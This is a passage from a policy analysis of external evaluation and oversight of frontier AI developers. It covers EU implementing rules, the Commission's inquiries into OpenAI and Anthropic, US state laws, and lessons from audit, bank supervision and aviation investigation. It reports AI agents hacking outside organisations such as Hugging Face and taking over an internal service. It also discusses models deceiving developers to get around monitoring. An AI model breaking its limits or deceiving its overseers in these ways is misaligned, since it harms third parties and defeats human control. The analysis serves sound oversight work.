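The final rules kept all three. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, says access "may include" them, along with the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the inspectors are doing. Each request must specify the access it requires, and that access must suit the evaluation's purpose, so a developer could challenge a demand for weights in an inquiry that didn't need them.

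On paper, these powers exceed what any external evaluator has obtained by agreement, including METR's team at Anthropic, whose access the company can withdraw.

Uuk had also asked for changes, and the Commission made some of them. The final rules require experts to declare their interests, which the draft did not, and let the Commission dismiss an expert whose independence comes into serious doubt. But the Commission need only "take into account" an expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The European Medicines Agency, by comparison, bars people who have worked for drug companies in the past three years from serving as its experts.

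Strict limits on past ties would also cause problems, because the evaluators who know frontier models best have usually worked with the models' developers. Uuk accepted this and proposed a lenient period until August 2028, followed by tighter limits. He also wanted experts to wait a year before taking a job with a developer, which the final rules don't require.

The biggest remaining gap is publication. Uuk wanted the Commission to publish a summary of each evaluation, without trade secrets. The final rules don't require this, and they oblige experts to keep what they learn confidential. The Commission could therefore examine a model's weights, find a serious problem and settle it with the developer without the public learning of the problem or the settlement. In this one respect, METR's redacted reports serve readers better than an inspection with much greater powers might.

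The Commission also needs enough staff to use its powers. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the office was adding 38 people and had launched a tool for tech workers to report illegal conduct confidentially. The EU's whistleblower directive protects self-employed people and contractors' staff as well as employees, so it may protect an external evaluator who uses the tool.

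### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission began by asking selected developers in early September about their security, the access they gave external evaluators, and what they did about evaluators' safety recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The last question may matter most for external evaluators, because they can rarely force a developer to act on a recommendation. A developer that expects a regulator to ask about its response has a reason to keep a good record.

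On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the same day that the office had sent requests about "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used".

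By early December, the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and relayed in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

Whether the Act applies to these incidents is disputed. It excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a laboratory by accident does not fit that definition well.

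The Commission told Soares that developers' duties apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, replied that the Act is product legislation, so it is hard to apply to a model that nobody has put on the market. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

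Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on an unreleased research model, for which the exemption looks strongest. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. If OpenAI had already put Sol on the European market, the Commission could reasonably ask whether the company had assessed the risk that the model would hack outsiders. The Commission would have a harder time using that argument to demand the research model's training records, which are probably more important for explaining the attack.

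Even if the Commission wins this argument, its strongest remedy may be of little use, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin told Soares that a developer could also say it had shut the model down and moved on to another. He suggested that regulators might require measures such as limits on internet access until a developer fixed its safety problems. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thought the law was strong enough but that the AI Office needed more political backing, money and expertise.

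If the exemption does cover these incidents, neither the Act nor the Code would guarantee outside scrutiny of a powerful model that a company keeps for its own use.

### California and New York

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York enacted a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December and then amended it. The main duties in both laws apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

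| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Who chooses an evaluator | The developer, if it wants one | The developer, if it wants one |
| What the evaluator may see | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer allows |
| Who receives the findings | The developer, with a summary for the public | The developer, with a summary for the public |
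| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives incident reports | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Audit duty that lawmakers dropped | Annual independent audits from 2030 | Annual independent audits |

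Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a safety framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it launches a new model, it must also say to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing those risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could satisfy both rules by saying so.

These disclosures still have some force because the developer must follow its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If it promises outside testing and skips it, the state attorney general can sue. But this also gives developers a reason to promise little. A developer can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

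The audits would have been a bigger change. An auditor would have checked each year whether the developer had complied with its own framework, instead of leaving the attorney general to find out from a leak or an accident. California's 2030 start date would have given auditors several years to agree on standards. Cotra objects that companies' safety claims are still too vague to audit. That is a reasonable argument for delaying the requirement but a weaker one for dropping it, since the prospect of an audit would have given developers a reason to write clearer promises.

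SB 53 covers internal models better than the European rules do. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. This applies even to models they haven't released. But the developer writes both the assessment and the summary, and the law doesn't require an outsider to check either.

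The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, so the attack on Hugging Face would not qualify on that ground. An incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception are exempt. ExploitGym tested hacking, so OpenAI would have trouble relying on this exemption, but it could still argue that the agents' deception did not make a catastrophe materially more likely. The European rule on serious cybersecurity breaches raises fewer of these questions.

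SB 53 forbids developers to punish employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports. An earlier version of the bill covered contractors and unpaid advisers, but the final law protects only employees. METR's staff at Anthropic are not Anthropic employees, so the law probably does not protect them. New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The state's general whistleblower law covers some individual contractors but may not protect someone employed by an evaluation company.

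Industry mainly complained that developers would face a different law in every state. In August 2025, OpenAI urged California to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the European Code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. That would have reduced paperwork, but an agreement with an agency is voluntary and a developer can end it. Anthropic supported SB 53 but said it would prefer a federal law.

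Safety advocates could argue that the penalties are too small to worry a large developer. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion could face a fine of up to $600 million in Europe, but at most $1 million per violation in California, which is about 26 minutes of its revenue.

### Federal bills and voluntary pledges

Congress has considered much stronger powers than the states adopted. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy test advanced models. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would pay at least $1 million for each day they broke the rules. The government would receive the findings and decide whether to involve outside assessors. Developers would no longer choose their evaluator, but one department would hold many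 of their secrets.

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the draft would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

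Both features have advantages. A licence could keep out newcomers when there are too few evaluators, and a court could stop an official from blocking a model for political reasons. But evaluators seldom produce evidence that would satisfy such a court. A finding as uncertain as METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration can justify precautions without proving that a catastrophe is imminent.

The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If a federal law replaced SB 53 without requiring audits or access, external evaluators could have less legal support than they do now.

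Congress can obtain evidence without a new law. On 30 September, METR's president, Chris Painter, testified to the Senate about AI agent incidents. A committee that wanted more than testimony could subpoena a developer's records or an evaluator's unredacted report. A private confidentiality agreement would not normally be a valid reason to refuse, and refusal could lead to a contempt charge. Committees rarely have the staff to interpret such material, so they would probably need help from evaluators.

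Companies have also made promises that carry no fine of their own. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, they pledged to partner with outside auditors or evaluators. Each company can choose a lenient partner, and it negotiates what the partner sees and who receives the findings. If a company falsely claimed in public to have kept the pledge, the Federal Trade Commission might be able to treat the claim as deceptive, but the penalty would be for the false statement, not for the missing evaluation.

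The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not. Signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The European Code also uses the word "appropriate", but it defines the word, and a regulator can ask questions about it. A company that signed only the Paris Call could decide for itself that outside testing of its riskiest model was not appropriate.

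## Financial audit and bank supervision

Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have outside auditors. A listed company needs its auditor's signature, so the auditor usually gets what it asks for, even though it can't force the company to comply. Bank examiners are government officials who can demand to see almost anything, but they keep most of their findings secret. AI evaluators have no legal powers, and developers don't need their signature, but evaluators could copy some of the rules that make audits work.

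### How an auditor gets information

Before 2002, executives often chose the auditor to check their company's accounts. Congress changed this in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Under the rules now in the U.S. Code, the auditor answers to an audit committee of board members who may take no fees from the company beyond their board pay. The committee hires the auditor, sets its pay and settles disputes between the auditor and management. The lead audit partner must hand over to someone else after five years. The audit firm may not keep the client's books, design its financial systems or run its internal audits, because it would be checking its own work.

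The auditor's access to records rests mainly on its contract and on what it can do if the company refuses. Near the end of the audit, executives must also sign a letter of written representations stating, among other things, that they have made all financial records available. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of listed companies and inspects their work. Its *AI 28 ARM Amendment* ("AI" here means "auditing interpretation") applies no materiality limit to the executives' statement about records, so they can't withhold a record on the grounds that it is too small to matter.

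If executives refuse to sign the letter, the auditor cannot give a clean opinion. The PCAOB's *AS 2805 ARM Amendment* also requires the auditor to reconsider how far it can trust their other statements. But a signed letter does not replace testing. METR's assurance checklist for GPT-5 resembled such a letter, except that METR sometimes had to accept OpenAI's answers in place of tests it could not run.

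Section 303 of Sarbanes-Oxley forbids a company's officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, to coerce, manipulate, mislead or fraudulently influence the auditor. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rule. According to the SEC's *Improper Influence on Conduct of Audits* (2003), people can break the rule without intending to deceive, if they should have known that their conduct could make the accounts materially misleading, and even if the attempt fails. Examples of improper influence include threatening to cancel the audit or trying to get a partner removed from it because the auditor objects to the accounts, and offering the auditor a future job. A supplier who confirms a false balance at an executive's request can also be liable. The SEC did not intend to punish honest mistakes or vigorous arguments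 about accounting.

AI evaluators have much patchier protection. Signatories of the European Code promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test a model after launch. California's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk might cover lying to an evaluator, but probably not threatening to end its access.

### Four opinions

An auditor's report ends in one of four standard ways:

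| Opinion | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair, except for the effects of a stated problem |
| Adverse | The accounts as a whole are not fair |
| Disclaimer | The auditor cannot give an opinion |

An error is material if it is big enough to matter to a reasonable investor.

Strict rules on the wording of audit reports are meant to stop a company or a timid auditor from hiding bad news. The PCAOB's *AS 3105* requires a qualified opinion to contain "except" or "exception", because a phrase such as "subject to" is not forceful enough. If the auditor couldn't check something, the exception must refer to the errors it might have found, not merely to the gap in its work. An auditor that disclaims an opinion must give its reasons but may not list the checks it did carry out, since the list could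 distract readers from the disclaimer. For the same reason, it may not offer favourable opinions on individual items in the accounts.

### When a company refuses access

Suppose a company reports a pre-tax profit of $100 million, and its auditor sets the materiality threshold at $5 million. The accounts include $30 million of inventory in a warehouse that the company won't let the auditor enter.

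If the goods don't exist, the company has understated its costs by $30 million, and its true profit is $70 million (assuming that last year's inventory was correct). The company would have to overstate the inventory by only a sixth of its reported value to reach the threshold. The auditor can't ignore the problem, and the outcome depends on what the company does next:

| What happens | Amount in question | Likely result |
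|---|---|---|
| The company relents in January, and the auditor counts everything and works back to the year-end figure | None | Unqualified opinion |
| The company lets the auditor count all but $4 million of the goods | $4 million unchecked | Possibly an unqualified opinion, if other errors don't push the total past $5 million |
| The company keeps the warehouse shut | $30 million unchecked | Disclaimer or resignation |
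| The auditor finds only $18 million of goods, and the company won't correct its accounts | $12 million wrong | Qualified or adverse opinion |

If a flood had closed the warehouse, the auditor might have given a qualified opinion, since the doubt concerns only one item. But when the client itself significantly restricts the audit, the auditor should ordinarily disclaim an opinion. In the last case, the auditor knows that the accounts are wrong and must not use a disclaimer to avoid telling investors so.

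The company would gain little by persuading its auditor to issue a qualified opinion. According to the SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* (2017), the agency's staff consider that an audit with a restricted scope does not meet the legal requirement, and they don't accept a disclaimer of opinion either. The company's annual report then counts as late, which can, for example, stop it from using a shorter form to sell new shares. Its executives would therefore normally much rather give the auditor access to the warehouse.

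The auditor's leverage therefore depends heavily on the SEC's refusal to accept disclaimers. If the SEC accepted them, a company with something to hide could publish one and continue as before. An AI developer can do roughly that today, because no American regulator will reject a model whose evaluator couldn't see enough to reach a conclusion.

### Reporting illegal acts

An auditor that comes across a possible crime can't simply leave it out of its report. Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act sets out whom it must tell:

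1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts.
2. As soon as practicable, it informs management and makes sure that the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential.
3. If the act has a material effect on the accounts and the company fails to deal with it, the auditor considers whether this failure would justify a non-standard opinion or resignation. If so, it reports to the full board as soon as practicable.
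4. The board has one business day to notify the SEC and must send the auditor a copy of the notice.
5. If no copy arrives, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC. It may also resign, but it must still send the report.

If the board receives the report on a Monday, the company has until Tuesday to tell the SEC, and the auditor has until Wednesday to do so itself. The law protects the auditor from private lawsuits over what it writes in such a report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

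The company gets a chance to act first, but it can't keep the matter quiet by doing nothing. The early stages are the weak point, because "as soon as practicable" leaves room for delay. The threshold is also high. The SEC's *PRA10A-1 Supporting Statement 2025* (2025) puts the average at about five reports a year over 29 years, or roughly 145 in total. There may be so few because the threat of a report makes companies fix problems early, as the SEC suggests, or because auditors avoid concluding that the conditions apply. The reports are not public, so outsiders can't easily tell which explanation is right.

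### When an auditor leaves

A listed company that loses its auditor must announce it within four business days, according to the law firm Cooley's guide *Auditor Changes and Disagreements Disclosure*. It can't wait for its annual report, even if that is due within days. Perkins Coie, another law firm, lists what the company must disclose, including whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, whether it had given anything other than a clean opinion in the past two years, and whether it had disagreed with the company.

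The company must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether it agrees with this account. Under SEC guidance, the company should disclose if the auditor declines to write one. A company can still describe a bitter dispute in bland language, but its former auditor may contradict it publicly.

In METR's 2026 pilot, by contrast, a company could read a damaging private report and withdraw without anyone outside learning that it had taken part.

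### Who checks the auditors

The PCAOB inspects audit firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least every three years if they audit fewer. Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and read parts of its files. Their most serious finding short of a wrong opinion is that the firm signed without enough evidence to support its opinion. Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*, give the share of inspected audits with this kind of deficiency, from reports that the PCAOB published on 13 August 2026:

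| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

These rates don't show what share of all audits are deficient, because inspectors mostly choose audits they think are risky. A deficiency doesn't prove that a company's accounts were wrong, either. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) explains that inspectors often can't tell whether they were, because they see the auditor's files and the company's public disclosures but have no direct access to the company's books or managers.

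The fall to 8% may overstate how much audits have improved. EY credits its own improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) notes that the SEC had recently replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget. The post estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance of such a large drop occurring by chance alone. It suggests, in what it calls speculation, that firms persuaded the new board or the SEC to remove findings, which firms can try to do in private before publication.

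The calculation makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether audits improved, inspectors became more lenient, or the PCAOB chose different audits to inspect. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable from year to year. It also doesn't publish its criticisms of a firm's quality controls if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, so the public record is incomplete.

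Even so, nobody inspects AI evaluators this way. An inspector with access to METR's confidential files could check whether the evidence Anthropic redacted supports METR's conclusions, then publish a verdict without revealing it. This would help with the complaint that readers cannot tell a tough evaluator from a friendly one. But the inspector would be another organisation holding the developer's secrets, and it would need to be independent of both the developer and the evaluator.

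### Enron and Wirecard

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and losses in partnerships that it kept off its balance sheet. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had excellent formal access to the company. Andersen's staff had permanent offices in Enron's headquarters, and the firm had taken over much of Enron's internal auditing.

Enron paid Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. In February 2001, senior Andersen partners discussed whether to keep such a risky client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. The next month, after Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen accounting expert who had objected to some of its methods, Andersen took him off Enron matters. Enron also misled Andersen, whose chief executive told Congress that the company had withheld a side agreement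 that would have changed how it had to account for a partnership.

Sarbanes-Oxley addressed several of these problems. Andersen could not do Enron's internal auditing today, and an executive who tried to get Bass removed for his objections might violate section 303. But companies still pay their auditors, and losing a large client still hurts an auditor. METR takes no fees from developers, which removes much of this pressure, but it needs continued access much as Andersen needed continued fees.

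Wirecard, a German payments company, failed in June 2020 when it emerged that €1.9 billion it claimed to hold in bank accounts in the Philippines probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had approved its accounts for about a decade. The Financial Times reported that Wirecard had also claimed to hold as much as €1 billion at a bank in Singapore, and that for several years EY didn't ask the bank directly about the money. EY relied instead on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and from a trustee who supposedly looked after the money.

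EY's audits of Wirecard could fail without anyone refusing EY access, because the many documents it received came from people who could have forged them. When auditors pressed for proof in 2020, the two Philippine banks named in the documents said that the documents were false and that Wirecard was not a customer.

Another audit firm, KPMG, did better by reporting what it could not establish. Wirecard's supervisory board had hired it to investigate after press reports of fraud. In April 2020, KPMG reported that it had not received enough evidence to confirm that much of Wirecard's business with outside partners was real. KPMG had not proved fraud, but Wirecard's shares fell by about a quarter the day the report came out.

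AI evaluators are much more exposed to falsified records, as in the Wirecard case, than to being refused access. OpenAI supplied both of the records that outside investigators compared after the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic supplied the benchmark scores behind METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration. There is no evidence that either company falsified anything. But AI evaluators often have no outside party who can confirm a developer's information, as a bank can confirm a balance for an auditor. Cloud providers could sometimes do this, for example by confirming how much computing power a developer had used. After an incident, an evaluator could compare the developer's logs with the victim's.

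### Bank examiners

Bank examiners can inspect a bank without being invited. In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and its examiners can by law examine all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. At the largest banks, teams of OCC examiners work on the same bank all year, reading internal reports and meeting managers. If they find something dangerous, the OCC can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its executives.

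Banks fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency through compulsory fees, but the agency sets the rates, so a bank can't reward a lenient examiner with more business. But it can switch to a different regulator by changing its charter type. Examiners can also become too sympathetic to people they see every day, so the law bars senior examiners from taking a job at a bank they supervised for a year after leaving the agency.

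The public sees very little of bank examiners' work. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5 and list the problems it must fix, but the bank is not allowed to reveal its rating or publish the examiners' report. Formal enforcement orders are generally public, but most problems never lead to one. The usual argument for secrecy is that bad news about a bank can make depositors rush to withdraw their money, which could destroy a bank that would otherwise have recovered.

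But secrecy also protects supervisors who act too slowly. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The Federal Reserve, which supervised the bank alongside a California state agency, had identified serious weaknesses in the bank's risk management but hadn't forced it to fix them in time. Because the findings were confidential, depositors and journalists couldn't press the supervisors to act on them.

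Anthropic has compared METR's embedded team to bank examiners, but METR can publish its findings and examiners mostly can't. The case for secrecy is also weaker for AI. A warning about a bank can cause a run, but a general warning that an AI developer's safeguards are poor would not by itself cause an accident. Details of a flaw could still help an attacker.

### What AI evaluation can borrow

Evaluators could adopt the scope-limited opinion without waiting for a law. When the UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5 without seeing its chain of thought, it warned readers that it had less visibility into that model. An auditor in its place would have had to go further, either by excluding from its opinion any sabotage that the hidden reasoning might have revealed or by giving no opinion on GPT-5's inclination to sabotage research. Evaluators could also copy the rule against surrounding a disclaimer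 with reassuring details.

If an outside evaluator disclaimed an opinion because a developer restricted its access, the disclaimer would embarrass the developer, but it would have much more force if somebody refused to accept it. The European AI Office, for example, could treat the developer's safety case as incomplete.

An escalation duty modelled on section 10A would need more changes. One business day is too long for an attack in progress, and the duty should also cover serious dangers that break no law. But the basic sequence would suit AI well. The developer would have a short time to report, and the evaluator would have to report if the developer didn't. A legal duty would also fit into existing contracts fairly easily, since OpenAI's published terms already let an evaluator disclose what the law requires.

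A rule requiring notice of departure would be the easiest to adopt. Developers and evaluators could agree to announce when an engagement starts and, within four business days, when it ends early. The evaluator could add a letter if it disagreed with the developer's explanation of why the engagement ended.

The clean opinion is much harder to transfer. A financial auditor checks accounts against detailed rules that companies, investors and regulators accept, and can measure most errors in dollars. In the warehouse example, the auditor never saw the goods but still knew the reported figure could be too high by at most $30 million, six times the threshold. An evaluator that can't see a developer's training data can't put a similar limit on how much that data could change its conclusions. The data might make no difference, or it might show that the developer had trained its model to hide its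 reasoning.

There are no agreed rules for deciding whether a model is acceptably safe, and no common unit for adding up the risks. The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues proposed grade how sure an auditor is, but do not specify how safe a model has to be. An evaluator can already check narrower claims, such as whether a developer released the model it tested or followed its own written procedure. A signed general statement that a company's AI was safe would look like an audit opinion but would express only the evaluator's own judgment.

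## Aviation safety investigation and certification

Auditors and bank examiners mostly look at companies that are running normally, but aviation also has investigators who take over after a crash. According to The News International's *Altman says AI accidents are coming* (2026), Sam Altman told a business conference in September 2026 that some accidents are unavoidable with new technology. He named two American agencies as models for AI: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents.

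The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, can demand evidence from a manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, lets manufacturers check much of their own work. Before two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, some key FAA staff did not know how powerful a new piece of the plane's flight-control software had become. NASA also runs a confidential system for reporting mistakes that did not end in an accident.

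### Powers after a crash

The international rules for investigating aircraft accidents are in Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The current edition is *Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2024), from ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency. It requires the country where an accident happens to investigate it or delegate the investigation to another country or a regional body. The investigators must be independent of the aviation regulator, whose own mistakes may have contributed to the accident. They decide the scope of the investigation and must have unrestricted access to the evidence without delay. Their sole aim is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame.

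Countries must also investigate serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened, if the aircraft weighs more than 2,250 kg. ICAO notes that an accident and a serious incident differ "only in the result". California's AI law, by contrast, counts a loss of control only if somebody dies or is injured.

In the United States, NTSB rules (2022) let investigators enter an accident site, copy any relevant record, question anyone with relevant knowledge and remove evidence. They can also issue subpoenas, which a federal court will enforce. The airline must preserve the wreckage and keep all its records, including internal memos, until the NTSB releases them. If OpenAI had been under a similar duty from 5 July 2026, when it found that agents had taken over an internal service, the duty would have prohibited it from erasing their messages the next day.

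Investigators can't use these powers to recover records that nobody kept. On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off a Boeing 737 MAX 9 shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told senators two months later that Boeing could not find any paperwork for the factory work on the panel, and that new footage had overwritten the security video. AI investigators would have the same problem if a developer had not logged what its agents did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers retain information for investigators, including activity logs and details of the tools an agent could use.

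### Bringing in the manufacturer

The NTSB can't know every aircraft as well as the company that built it, so it invites organisations involved in an accident to join the investigation as "parties". These may include the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. Only the FAA has a right to take part. The others must offer technical knowledge that the investigators need.

Parties send engineers to small groups. An NTSB investigator leads each group, which documents one aspect of the accident. The engineers must sign the NTSB's *Certification of Party Representative*, which forbids them to withhold relevant information. Lawyers, insurers and representatives of people claiming damages may not take part. A company that reviews its own conduct after the accident must tell the NTSB and hand over the results. After the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, the outside investigators did not see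 OpenAI's own report before it came out.

The parties to an NTSB investigation help only to establish the facts. They can submit proposed findings, but NTSB staff analyse the evidence separately, and the NTSB alone determines the probable cause.

A manufacturer facing large lawsuits still has a reason to steer the investigation towards somebody else's mistake. A RAND study of the NTSB from around 2000 warned about this conflict of interest and advised the agency to draw more on outside experts. Victims' families may also resent that the manufacturer's engineers can take part in the investigation while their own experts cannot. But the parties often have opposing interests, so an airline's engineers have good reason to object if the manufacturer's engineers blame the pilots too readily.

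AI investigators could use this arrangement too. In the Hugging Face case, engineers from OpenAI, Hugging Face and any other company whose systems the agents had entered could have compared their logs.

### Who may speak, and when

AI evaluators often need a developer's approval to publish, whereas in an NTSB investigation the manufacturer needs the investigators' approval. The manufacturer and other parties to the investigation may not release information from it before the NTSB does, or comment publicly on the cause until the NTSB has adopted its final report.

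Boeing broke these rules during the investigation of the Portland accident. It had signed the party agreement on 7 January 2024, and the NTSB had reminded it of its obligations in March. On 25 June, a senior Boeing executive gave reporters non-public information about the investigation and speculated about possible causes. Two days later, the NTSB (2024) wrote to Boeing's chief executive that some of this information was inaccurate or new to its own investigators. It also objected that Boeing had portrayed the investigation as a search for the person who worked on the panel.

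The NTSB considered removing Boeing from the investigation, but instead kept it as a party with the same duties and took away most of the benefits. Boeing lost access to the information investigators were producing. At a hearing in August, it would have to appear under subpoena and could not question other participants. NTSB's *Boeing Sanctioned for Sharing Non-Public Investigative Information With Media* (2024) adds that the agency would give details of the breach to the Justice Department's fraud division, which was already investigating Boeing over its dealings with the FAA before the 737 MAX crashes. According to Swezey's *NTSB Sanctions Boeing for Disclosing Confidential Information*, Boeing said it had meant to make clear its responsibility for the accident and deeply regretted some of its comments.

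The sanction hurt Boeing because it lost access to information that lets a party learn early what went wrong with its product and start fixing it. A fine would have had little effect on Boeing, since the maximum civil fine for breaking the NTSB's main investigation rules was only $1,850 in 2022.

A ban on talking would be dangerous if investigators could also stay silent indefinitely. Annex 13 therefore recommends a preliminary report within 30 days for accidents that attract wide public attention. The final report should come out within 12 months if possible. If it doesn't, the investigators must publish a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident. The NTSB took more than 17 months to finish the Portland investigation. In June 2025, it found that Boeing had failed to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight.

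Annex 13 also lets interested countries, including those where the aircraft was designed and built, comment on a draft of the report. They normally have 30 days, and can ask for 60. The investigators must either include the substance of a comment in the report or, if the country prefers, append the comment. The manufacturer can comment through its government. This would be a good rule for AI reports, because a developer could correct errors and put its objections on record but could not remove the evaluator's conclusion.

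The NTSB can publish trade secrets if it needs them to support a key finding, a safety recommendation or its statement of the probable cause, but it must give the company at least ten days' notice. Under such a rule, Anthropic could have argued against publishing the evidence behind METR's estimate of the company's acceleration, but METR would have decided. The rule would need an extra exception for AI because Anthropic's stated worry was that the evidence could help other developers move faster. Publishing a trade secret about an aircraft door doesn't carry that risk.

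Investigators keep some information private. They are not allowed to release cockpit audio to the public, and Annex 13 restricts the use of witness statements outside the investigation, because people who expect their words to appear in court may stop talking. In the United States, nobody may use any part of an NTSB report in a lawsuit for damages over the accident. People who sue therefore have to prove the cause themselves, but they can use the underlying facts, and a party to the investigation cannot later claim legal privilege over records it received through it.

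### Warnings and recommendations

Annex 13 requires investigators to recommend urgent safety measures at any stage of an investigation, without waiting for the final report. They must also inform the security authorities immediately if they suspect sabotage or a hijacking.

A country that receives a recommendation must reply within 90 days, explaining what it will do or why it will do nothing. The NTSB can't make anyone comply, but the public can see which advice the FAA has resisted. The NTSB made 33 recommendations to the FAA after an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*, reported that the NTSB had rejected 11 of the FAA's responses. For example, the FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In, which shows pilots the aircraft around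 them.

### Confidential reports of mistakes

Many dangerous mistakes harm nobody, and only the people who made them may know about them. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

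The FAA set up a national reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over collecting the reports in 1976. It has since received more than two million through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, send alerts about urgent hazards and put many of the reports in a public database.

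FAA rules forbid the agency from using information in these reports to punish people, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it will waive the penalty for someone who filed a report within ten days, as long as the violation was accidental, did not show a lack of competence and was the person's first in five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

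| What a pilot does | What happens |
|---|---|
| Misreads an instruction, flies 500 feet too high and reports it within ten days | The FAA waives any fine or suspension |
| Makes the same mistake but reports it a month later | The FAA can impose a penalty, but can't use the report as evidence |
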